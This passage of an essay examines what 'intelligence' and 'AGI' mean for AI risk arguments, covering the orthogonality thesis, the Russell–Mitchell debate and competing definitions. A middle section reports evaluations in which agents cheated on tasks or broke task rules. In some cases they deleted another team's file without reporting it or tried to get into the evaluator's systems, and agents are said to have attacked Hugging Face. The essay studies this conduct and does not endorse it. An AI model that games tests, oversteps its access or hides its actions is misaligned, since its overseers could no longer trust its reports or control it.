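The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals is already dangerous if its goal is to make paperclips. It might need to understand engineering, psychology and even ethics, but it would use that understanding to make paperclips. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that couldn't serve some goal.

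He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since people can. He also agrees that it would act on any goal it adopted, because he defines an AI's "goal" as whatever it acts to bring about. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. He mainly argues that reflection would rarely lead it to change that goal.

Suppose the paperclip machine considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. While it decides, its only standard for comparing the two goals is which would lead to more paperclips, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its current goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the machine and threatens to destroy it along with every paperclip in sight, but offers to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the machine takes up ecosystem preservation. The machine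 then changes its goal, but it still makes that choice by counting paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so must have had a different goal all along, such as "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes part of what he is defending, that a machine can have a fixed final goal.

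Müller and Cannon called it arbitrary to suppose that a super-powered Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Häggström replies that it could consider both thoughts. Whether it would accept the one about promises depends on what "better" means. If it means "leads to more wins at Go", the thought is false, and an intelligent machine avoids believing falsehoods. If it means something independent of the machine's goal, such as "causes less suffering", the machine can agree that the thought is true and still break the promise, because it doesn't care about suffering.

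That leaves moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody wants. Moral truth would stop the paperclip machine only if three things held: such truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three hold but admits that he can't rule it out, and that most of his reply would fail if they did. Even then, people might not be safe. If pleasure were all that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might turn human bodies into some other arrangement of matter that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

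Häggström therefore treats the Tall Order as one more uncertainty in the estimate. Someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10%, but who sees a one in five chance that moral truth would remove it entirely, should lower the estimate to 8%. Häggström's own figure for the next hundred years is about 10%. He also reports the researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflection might lead an AI towards one of several stable goals. Its designers would then have less freedom to choose its goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would need to start it near a stable goal they could accept.

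Häggström is more convincing than Müller and Cannon on the charge of equivocation. Both premises can use Legg and Hutter's sense of "intelligence", as long as the range of environments includes dealing with people. Müller and Cannon make instrumental intelligence look harmless by starting from a program limited to Go or chess. A machine that can also reason about everything else would not necessarily be more likely to give up its goal. But Häggström has shown this only for a machine with a fixed final goal, and it is an open question whether the systems companies build have one.

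### What Müller conceded, and a further ambiguity

Müller discussed the paper with its critics online and conceded that people who worry about AI mostly believe that a superintelligence *could* escape control, whereas his version of the singularity claim was that it *would*. He also offered a tidier version of the argument: if there is a realistic prospect of a system that is both beyond human control and able to have any goal, humanity faces an existential risk; there is such a prospect; so humanity faces that risk. This version is valid, but Müller doubts its second premise. He suspects that a system with enough breadth to escape control would also be able to reconsider its goals, which is a claim about machines that he could make without the word "intelligence".

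Some critics questioned whether people ever change their final goals, or only find better ways of pursuing them. A man whose parents raised him to make paperclips might stop once he left home, because his goal all along had been their approval. Müller replied that he and Cannon had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and allowed that an agent might need some fixed goal to judge anything. He also argued that people who picture AI as purely instrumental should explain how that picture fits the machines companies are building. This demand is reasonable, because developers train a language model on human writing and then reward it for certain kinds of answers, without ever writing down a single goal for it to maximise.

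Defenders of the risk argument face a separate charge of equivocation, over the words "can go with" in the orthogonality thesis. On a weak reading, the thesis is only that a highly intelligent system with almost any goal is possible. On a strong reading, a system's intelligence is almost no guide to its goals, and since few possible goals include concern for people, a superintelligence would very probably be hostile or indifferent to us. Bostrom's arguments support the weak reading. Critics charge that defenders rely on the weak reading when challenged and on the strong one when estimating how likely disaster is.

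The weak thesis justifies including a harmful superintelligence in a risk assessment, because it denies that a superintelligence must be benign, but it does not give the probability of one. Almost every developer wants a system that does not kill people. If such a system is about as easy to build as any other kind, the probability could be low even though the weak thesis is true, but it could be high if training is unreliable. Arguing for either probability requires evidence about how developers train systems and how those systems then behave.

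### Russell against Mitchell

In February 2021 Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated on the Munk Debates podcast. The motion was that the attempt to build true AI poses "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Russell supported it, comparing AI developers to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and turned his food and his family to gold. He argued that a system with one fixed objective, such as maximizing clicks on a web page, treats everything else as irrelevant. Mitchell opposed the motion. The Computing Community Consortium reported that she thought superintelligence was too far off to be a short-term danger and that people should worry instead about surveillance, bias and the use of untrustworthy systems.

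Much of the debate was about the word "intelligence". Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would grasp what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. A machine that used up all the energy in the universe on a simple errand would lack ordinary common sense, so nobody should call it superhumanly intelligent. She had made the case at more length in an opinion piece, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell, 2019), replying to Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by getting rid of all the humans. She argued that human intelligence is a tightly integrated whole, and that a machine could not be generally intelligent without "common sense, values and social judgment", which would restrain how it pursued its goals. She admitted that she couldn't prove this. She also expected generally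 intelligent AI to take many decades, if not centuries. That forecast now looks too long, but her argument about common sense doesn't depend on it.

Part of this disagreement is verbal. Russell was talking about machines that can steer events towards a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell wouldn't call a machine intelligent unless it also had some sense of what matters to people. Russell's climate system would be just as dangerous if she declined to call it intelligent. But she also claims that no one can build a broadly competent machine that lacks values and social judgement. If she is right, Russell's climate system will never exist. Müller suspects something similar, and this is the part of the dispute that a risk assessor needs to settle.

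Mitchell's phrase conflates knowing what people want with acting on that knowledge. Common sense would help a machine with the first, but the second would take something more. A con artist needs to know what his victim wants as well as a good friend does. Better understanding would therefore prevent accidents in which a machine takes an instruction too literally, but it wouldn't help with a machine that understands the instruction and has other priorities.

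There is now evidence that models can recognise a limit and go past it, as many of the Hugging Face agents did. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests in which models had to hack into a simulated network to find a hidden string of characters, under rules about what they could touch. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions.

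Models may break the rules in such tests because the rules are vague and they misunderstand them. To address this possibility, the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, and reviewers checked all 1,518 runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the ordinary instructions. The rate fell to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Some of the original cheating may have come from misunderstanding, although the threat of failure could also explain the fall. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the cheating that remained, and eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest wording.

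Mitchell could say that these models are not truly intelligent and so are not counterexamples to her claim. She would then need to say what a truly intelligent model could do that these cannot, apart from behaving well. Otherwise her claim would be true by definition, and it would not help a company decide whether to give an agent access to its files.

### Does good conduct come with capability?

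Without the word "intelligence", the question is whether more capable AI systems are more likely to do what people intend, even when they are free to do otherwise. If good values come with broad competence, more capable models should misbehave less often, including models that developers have not specially trained to behave. If the strong orthogonality thesis is right, capability alone should make no difference. The weak thesis is compatible with either result.

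All five models that AISI examined in its cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告* that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), its successor GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). Chance could explain the gaps between these three rates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had somewhat lower rates, at 9.1% and 7.8%. AISI concluded that how a company trains a model substantially affects how much it cheats. These figures are minimums because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

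Newer results look better for Mitchell. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.1% for the earlier Opus 5. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the estimates are rough (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but errors of that size would not close the gap between Astra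 and Grok.

OpenAI and Anthropic changed their training to improve capability and conduct at the same time, and after July they had an obvious reason to work on cheating, so these numbers don't show that capability produces good conduct. Google's models may differ from OpenAI's in capability, in how much effort their makers put into preventing cheating, and in how far training had rewarded cheating to begin with. Developers commonly train agents by rewarding them for getting results, even when they get them by a shortcut, so the same training that makes a model more capable can also teach it to cheat.

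The rate of cheating also depends on whether a model can do the task honestly. Cheating can therefore become rarer as models improve, even if they remain just as likely to cheat on tasks they can't do honestly. AISI's most extreme case came from a test that was impossible to pass because AISI had misconfigured it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. A strong model that very rarely cheats on ordinary tasks might behave quite differently on an impossible one.

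InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. The study is another sign that training shapes conduct, but it does not rule out Müller's suspicion about far more capable systems, which might reflect on their goals in ways that current models don't.

A cleaner test would use a series of increasingly capable models, all with the same training in how to behave or with none. Researchers would give each model tasks it could honestly complete about half the time, so that cheating would help each one about equally, and would check its actions independently of its own reports. If cheating fell steadily as capability increased, the result would support Mitchell and Müller. If the rate stayed flat, it would support the strong orthogonality thesis, at least over the range tested. Even this experiment would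 measure only whether models follow the rules of a task, which is much narrower than the ethical insight Müller and Cannon have in mind.

Whatever the trend, a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, as AISI points out. If Astra's rate of 0.8% carried over to a million ordinary tasks, it would cheat in about 8,000 of them, and the harm would depend on what it had access to in each one.

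## The case that naming is a political choice

Russell's climate machine would be just as dangerous whether or not Mitchell called it intelligent. But "intelligent" is usually a compliment, and people tend to trust whoever receives it. Mitchell may have been recommending that nobody call a machine intelligent if it has no sense of what matters to people. Someone could accept every fact she stated and still reject that recommendation.

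Several philosophers and critics of the AI industry think that many fights over "intelligence" and "AGI" are about which systems deserve trust, money and admiration, and who gets to decide. If they are right, banning the word too early would hide a real disagreement, so people should argue about the word openly.

### Arguing about a word by using it

Two people share an office. One says it is cold and the other says it isn't. Both have seen that the thermometer reads 18°C, and both know that English has no fixed temperature at which "cold" begins. Their real disagreement is about whether to turn on the heating, and each uses the word in the way that helps their side.

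The philosophers David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in conflicting ways to press their views of how it should be used. They have developed the idea since 2013, with examples such as whether a horse can be an "athlete" and whether waterboarding is "torture". Someone in the office who calls 18°C "cold" is implicitly proposing that it should count as cold, and the listener picks up the proposal.

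*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell 2023) distinguishes such disputes from ones about how people in fact use a word, which a survey could settle. It also notes that such disputes can be about more than where to set a threshold. The office workers agree that "cold" is about temperature, but two people arguing over "violence" may disagree about what sort of thing the word should cover. "Intelligence" is more like "violence" than "cold" in this respect.

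Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI system that drafts advice about patients. The vendor calls it intelligent, and a nurse objects that it only predicts text. Both know how developers train such systems. The nurse may be predicting that it will fail on patients unlike those in its training data, which a trial could test. Or she may expect it to do fairly well but still not want the hospital to call it intelligent, because she thinks doctors would then stop checking its drafts. The vendor wants the word used for much the same reason, since a buyer will pay more for drafts that need less checking.

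Plunkett and Sundell say these negotiations vary in the speakers' motives, their audience, how widely they want their usage to apply, and the kind of value they appeal to. All four help to interpret the nurse's remark. She may care about patients or about her own workload. She may mean her remark for the vendor or for the managers. She may want the word kept out of the hospital's training leaflet, or want everybody to avoid it. She may think the word is unfair to human staff or that it gives people false expectations.

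Chalmers's method would uncover a good part of this. If the nurse and the vendor stop saying "intelligent", they can still disagree about whether a doctor must check every draft. But Chalmers doesn't count a disagreement about how people ought to use the word, and the hospital has a reason to. The staff will call the system something after the meeting, and the name could affect how carefully they read its drafts, though it would take experiments to find out whether names have such effects. So the hospital has to choose a name as well as a rule about checking.

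Plunkett and Sundell usually argue only that a particular dispute can plausibly be read as a metalinguistic negotiation, and rarely claim to have shown that it is one. They also think people often express several disagreements at once. These are reasons not to dismiss a factual objection as politics. The nurse may have a view about how the word should be used and also be right that the system fails on unusual patients.

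### Values in definitions of AGI

A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a soldier courageous reports how the soldier behaved and also approves of it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that "intelligence" is a thick concept, because anyone who judges behaviour intelligent has to decide which behaviour is desirable. It concludes that whoever defines or measures intelligence builds values into the result. "AGI" has the same problem, and defining it also involves a value judgement about what is worth building, since people who define AGI are usually describing something they hope to build.

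The most explicit example is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by "economically valuable work" and so leaves out work that nobody pays for. Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Fridman's test of a billion-dollar company, which Huang accepted, is similar. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested instead that a machine should walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

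Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers cannot avoid such choices by offering a definition merely as a shared standard. Their main example is *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues that was meant to give researchers a common language for comparing models. The paper favors measurable criteria, yet it also recommends including tasks that are hard to measure, because people value more than economic output. It leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although making coffee is no harder to score than many mental tasks.

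These choices can affect a risk assessment by directing attention towards some abilities and away from others:

| Choice in the definition | Examples that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss | What an assessor who relied on it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count only paid work | OpenAI's charter | Skills that few employers pay for, such as stalking or defrauding people |
| Count only mental tasks | *Levels of AGI* | Harm that requires handling objects, as in a laboratory |
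| Count only results, whatever process produces them | *Levels of AGI* | Signs from inside the system of how it will behave in untested conditions |

This is a good reason to ask who chose a definition and for what purpose, but not to treat claims that use the definition as matters of opinion. OpenAI chose to define AGI by paid work, but whether a system can do most paid work is a factual question that people who would have chosen another definition can still answer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves mention a related argument, that nobody knows yet whether a machine must think like a human to get human results, and that a definition shouldn't assume the answer.

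They also claim that researchers lack an agreed definition of intelligence because their values conflict. That seems too strong. Bach and Agüera y Arcas disagree about whether a machine that had to read the whole internet can be intelligent. The two may disagree partly because they admire different things, but also because they expect different things from a machine that learns so slowly.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. They argue that large companies now make most of these choices and present them as technical ones.

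### A word for ranking people

People were ranking one another by intelligence long before anyone applied the word to machines. In a 2020 paper, *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that the word still carries associations from this history. European colonisers claimed that the people they ruled were less intelligent, and men said the same of women to justify excluding them from universities and public office. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, ranked races by supposed ability and wanted the ablest people to have more children.

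Early intelligence tests made such rankings seem precise. Alfred Binet designed his in France in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. American psychologists soon adapted it to label people "feeble-minded", and many states passed laws allowing officials to sterilise people with that label. The US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927, in a case about a young woman named Carrie Buck. Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under such laws.

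Cave has also suggested that the history helps explain why people fear superintelligence, since those who believe the clever are entitled to rule have reason to worry about a cleverer machine. He may be right about where some of the fear comes from, but a danger can be real even if people fear it for a bad reason. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents, for example, did not depend on anyone's beliefs about whether the clever should rule.

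Blili-Hamelin and colleagues review objections to the idea that a single factor underlies people's scores on different cognitive tests. One objection is that a common cause could make scores rise and fall together, but so could other causal arrangements. They argue that this objection also applies to the search for a general factor in AI systems. A company that builds a bigger model usually trains it on more data of every kind, so the model's scores in chemistry and coding could rise together even if neither skill helped with the other. In that case, a forecaster who expected all abilities to keep rising together would be wrong about a model trained mainly on one of them.

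### Who gains from calling it AGI

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender, both prominent critics of the AI industry, argue that "AGI" is a vague name for a technology that is somehow supposed to bring endless abundance. They say executives use the term to avoid accountability while collecting billions in investment and public money.

The vagueness of "AGI" matters because nobody can hold a company to a promise that has no agreed content. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was spending heavily on AGI, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Such a promise can also excuse harm that is already happening. Hanna and Bender's best example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI would solve climate change. They also think hopes for AGI helped motivate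 a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 as part of a bill, but the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Schmidt's argument is bad, but it would be just as bad if he had promised "very capable software". The examples show that powerful people use the word "AGI" to make convenient promises, but not how much the word itself adds. Hanna and Bender also advise readers who hear about the promise *or threat* of AGI to ask what problems the speaker wants to paper over. That advice is sensible for a sales pitch but less useful for a warning, because a person with a bad motive may still have found a real danger, and a hospital can't work out how likely a break-in is from the speaker's motive.

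The complaint about flattering names began inside the field. In a 1976 essay called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott scolded his colleagues for "wishful mnemonics". He worried mainly that programmers would fool themselves by naming part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then half believing that it understood or had goals. He told them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 carried out some part of understanding. He also mocked the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, and thought it should have been called something like "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

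In 2026, Bender, Nanna Inie and Peter Zukerman proposed replacing human terms for AI more generally. Bender had already been calling chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". A writer who followed their proposal would say that a model "produced false statements" rather than "hallucinated", or that developers "adjusted the model to fit the data" rather than that the model "learned". The first swap loses almost nothing, because "hallucinated" suggests a mind that has lost touch with reality, which doesn't help a reader who wants to know how often a model gets facts wrong. Other human terms, such as METR's "motivated", are harder to give up because they help people predict what agents will do.

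### The "super intelligence" campaign

The US government tried to change the name in the opposite direction. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He thought that "artificial" undersold the technology, and said of the new name, "It sounds much better. It is much better, and it's much more accurate." He hoped that other countries would adopt the term too (AFP, in RTL Today, *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026).

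A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). He had hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch that day to discuss the risks of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The White House explained in a fact sheet that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The only consultation the order cites is an online poll of Trump's followers, in which "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

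Technology leaders differed over the name. EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) noted that Meta had been promoting "personal superintelligence" since at least July 2025 and that Elon Musk said "SI" on a Tesla call on 21 October. Many others seemed to ignore the idea, according to PC Format's *Musk oraz Zuckerberg ulegają Trumpowi i wymieniają AI na SI* (2026). Stanciuc reported that the document Trump posted carried the signatures of six executives, including Huang, Brockman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described what the executives signed as a separate accord, so their signatures are weak evidence that they all wanted the name.

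Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* objected that "super intelligence" already meant something entirely different. The writer David Litt thought that people already stressed the "intelligence" in AI too much and the artifice too little (Litt, 2026, *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in.

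This is an unusually clear case of metalinguistic negotiation. Stanciuc reported that the order applies "SI" to whatever US law already defines as AI (Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition), so the two sides agree about which systems they are discussing. Both sides think the name matters, even though the dispute looks empty by Chalmers's method. Trump wants people to admire the technology, while his critics want people to view it critically.

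Trump made one factual claim, that the new name is more accurate. Some models outperform people at many things, but the order covers all AI, and a program that recommends films is not better than people at virtually everything. The claim is therefore false of the category as a whole.

Critics may be right that the new name serves a policy. In the same speech, Trump rejected international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme" and compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. The leaders of more than 20 countries had just asked for binding safety measures. But he said the scheme would control "artificial intelligence", using the old name, so he evidently did not need the new one to refuse oversight.

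The renaming could do more harm by giving "superintelligence" a second meaning. Researchers already use the word for the far more capable systems in the best-known arguments about human extinction. If officials also use it for today's film recommendation software, someone can argue that superintelligence has arrived and everyone is fine, so the warnings were wrong. That argument uses the word in two different senses, but a listener who has heard only the official usage would have no easy way to notice.

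The campaign also shows how a dispute over a word can intrude on a question about danger. On 13 November a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States. When a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, about the possibility that AI had caused it, he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," and then said that nobody could rule anything out. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, acknowledged that Mullin almost seemed to be joking, but much of the reaction Hendrix collected was about the word, while the cause of the failure was still unknown.

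### When a modest name misleads

Critics of the industry can also mislead people by choosing a name that makes a capable system sound harmless. Some say a language model is "only text prediction." Text prediction is a fair description of how developers first train the model, but "only" implies limits on what it can do that the description doesn't support. A chess program could likewise be described as only doing arithmetic, though the best ones beat every human player.

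Hanna and Bender came close to this mistake in 2025. They described chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words, and treated the idea that such a program could do science autonomously as part of the myth. About a year later, agents built on language models broke into Hugging Face. They did it by producing text, much of it commands that computers carried out. A security team that thought of language models as a fancier autocomplete would have had little reason to prepare for such an attack.

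McDermott's advice also counts against such names. Calling a program G0034 leaves open whether it understands anything. Someone who calls it a "text extruder" has decided that question before looking, as did the programmer who called it UNDERSTAND.

Critics can reasonably reply that a plain name need not make a thing sound safe. Governments regulate asbestos and lead paint, though nobody considers either intelligent. Plain language can also make it easier to see who is responsible. "Rogue agents attacked Hugging Face" leaves out the company, while "OpenAI ran software that broke into Hugging Face" is equally true and prompts a listener to ask why OpenAI ran it without the usual filters and didn't notice what it was doing. This wording fits Hanna and Bender's concern with accountability, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the software was weak.

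The reply works better for assigning blame than for predicting what will happen. Knowing that the software belonged to OpenAI would not have helped anyone foresee that it would search for the grader's code. Predicting that requires a description of how the agents behave, including some of the mental words Bender would like to replace.

Critics can add that overestimating a system is dangerous too. A doctor who trusts a draft because an "intelligent" system wrote it may miss an error that harms a patient, and it becomes easier to stop checking when the drafts are usually right. So the nurse may have good reason to keep "intelligent" out of the leaflet for doctors, where the main danger is too much trust. The hospital's security staff are more at risk of underestimating the system, so they would be unwise to describe it in their plans only as "text prediction".

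## The case for a better definition

Someone who thinks that "intelligent" implies too much and "text prediction" too little could keep "intelligent" and define it precisely. Scientists have done this with many everyday words. "Heat" was vague until physicists defined it, and they did not need to stop using the word.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the best reason to seek a better definition. A concept determines what researchers try to explain, what they accept as evidence and how they measure progress. The researchers who founded AI in the 1950s never defined intelligence, so each group judged progress by its own tasks, and the meaning of the word shifted as machines succeeded at them. People who judge risk have a similar problem. Forecasters want to know whether abilities rise together as models improve, and they can only find out if someone measures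 general ability in the same way for several years. A fixed definition would also make it harder for a company to declare success on tasks it picked itself, and for a sceptic to change what the word means whenever a machine qualifies.

### From everyday "fish" to a zoological class

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, in which people replace a vague concept with a more exact one made for a stated purpose. *Conceptual engineering* (Thomasson, 2021) retells one of his examples, the word "fish". People once used it for sea creatures in general, including whales. Biologists could find little that all these animals shared apart from living in water. Zoologists narrowed the concept to cold-blooded vertebrates that have gills throughout their lives, and could then say a great deal that was true of nearly all of them. Calling a whale a fish in the older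 sense was not a mistake about whales, but that sense was not much use for biology.

Carnap judged a new concept by four criteria:

- Similarity: people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one, though some cases may drop out, as whales did.
- Exactness: it has explicit rules of use that connect it to other precise concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state many general laws.
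- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

It is easy to write an exact definition. "AGI is any model whose name begins with G" is exact, but it isn't fruitful. Fruitfulness is much harder to achieve, and it matters most to someone judging risk. For that purpose, a definition of intelligence is fruitful if a system's score helps predict something else, such as whether the system can do a task it hasn't been tested on.

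### Four definitions

Legg and Hutter turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from what has happened so far. An environment $\mu$ responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. $\Upsilon$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its expected rewards, with simpler environments counting for more. If the shortest program for one environment has 3 bits and the shortest for another has 10, their weights are 1/8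 and 1/1,024, so a perfect result in the simpler environment adds 128 times as much as a perfect result in the other.

On this definition, achievement means reward, however the agent obtains it. Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$, because the sum is infinite and no program can work out $K$ for every environment. $K$ also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Nguyen regards such formulas as idealisations to study, and other researchers have tried to build practical tests based on the same idea by generating environments automatically. A further problem for risk assessment is that breaking into one hospital's computer network would add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a simulation of that network would need a very long program.

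In 2019, François Chollet proposed a different definition of intelligence, the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. He argued that a developer can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone shows little about intelligence. A program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games is highly skilled but may be a slow learner. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet later co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

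Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle, instead of setting a single threshold. "Emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" ones match at least the median skilled adult, "expert" ones the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" ones the 99th, while "superhuman" ones outperform everyone. A system can reach any of these levels in one narrow area or in general, and "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. The paper grades autonomy separately, so a system that acts only when prompted can still reach a high level.

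In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and 32 others defined AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of testing people. The theory gave them ten domains, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and several kinds of memory. They weighted the domains equally and adapted human tests for each one. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The definition requires proficiency in every domain, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for an inability to store memories.

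This definition is exact and stays close to what people mean by human intelligence, but borrowing from psychology raises a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists checked their tests on humans, and a memory test that works well on people may measure something else in a machine that can search its own files.

### Different verdicts on the same systems

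*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares what different definitions imply about one set of models. It examines a simplified version of a common claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. "Current" refers to the models in its sources from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition | What counts as an achievement | Are the models AGI? |
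|---|---|---|
| Better than people at cognitive tasks | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if one accepts the set as broad enough |
| OpenAI's charter | Doing most paid work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
| *Levels of AGI* | Performance and breadth together | No, only "Emerging" |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | A full profile of human abilities | No |
| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | No |

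Some critics also hold that no single definition is possible or desirable, and so decline to give a verdict. Aguilera Briones points out that the claim and the psychometric definition both compare machines with a "well-educated adult", but the claim requires them to outperform that adult only on selected tasks, while the definition requires them to match the adult's whole profile. People who notice only the comparison may think the models have passed the harder test.

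Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families and scored them without outside raters, and acknowledges that others would have to repeat the exercise to validate it. The scores (high, partial or low on matters such as exactness and stability) therefore deserve little weight. The finding that the verdicts disagree is more reliable, because anyone can read the definitions and see that they require different things.

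The "no" in the last row rested on evidence that was already old when the paper came out in June 2026. That evidence was the winning entry in a 2025 contest, which used a small model with 4 billion parameters and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in Chollet's series. On 9 June 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed Claude Fable 5, a leading commercial model, at 89.2% on the same series of puzzles. Aguilera Briones tied every verdict to the dates of its sources, but a reader who took the table as a judgement on the models of that summer would have been badly misled.

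In September, AGI Society compared Astra against earlier proposed tests of AGI, starting from the premise that no test is generally accepted. Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do. A proposal by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage lists ten very different tasks and treats success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For Turing's imitation game, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra. OpenAI's figures for Astra were uneven: 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 72.6% on a test of using a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools. Someone who gives mathematics a lot of weight will be more impressed by these results than someone who looks for a full range of abilities.

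The comparison also shows that a definition has to specify what counts as one system. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Someone judging what Astra can do should credit it only with formalising and verifying the proof, though someone judging OpenAI should also count producing it.

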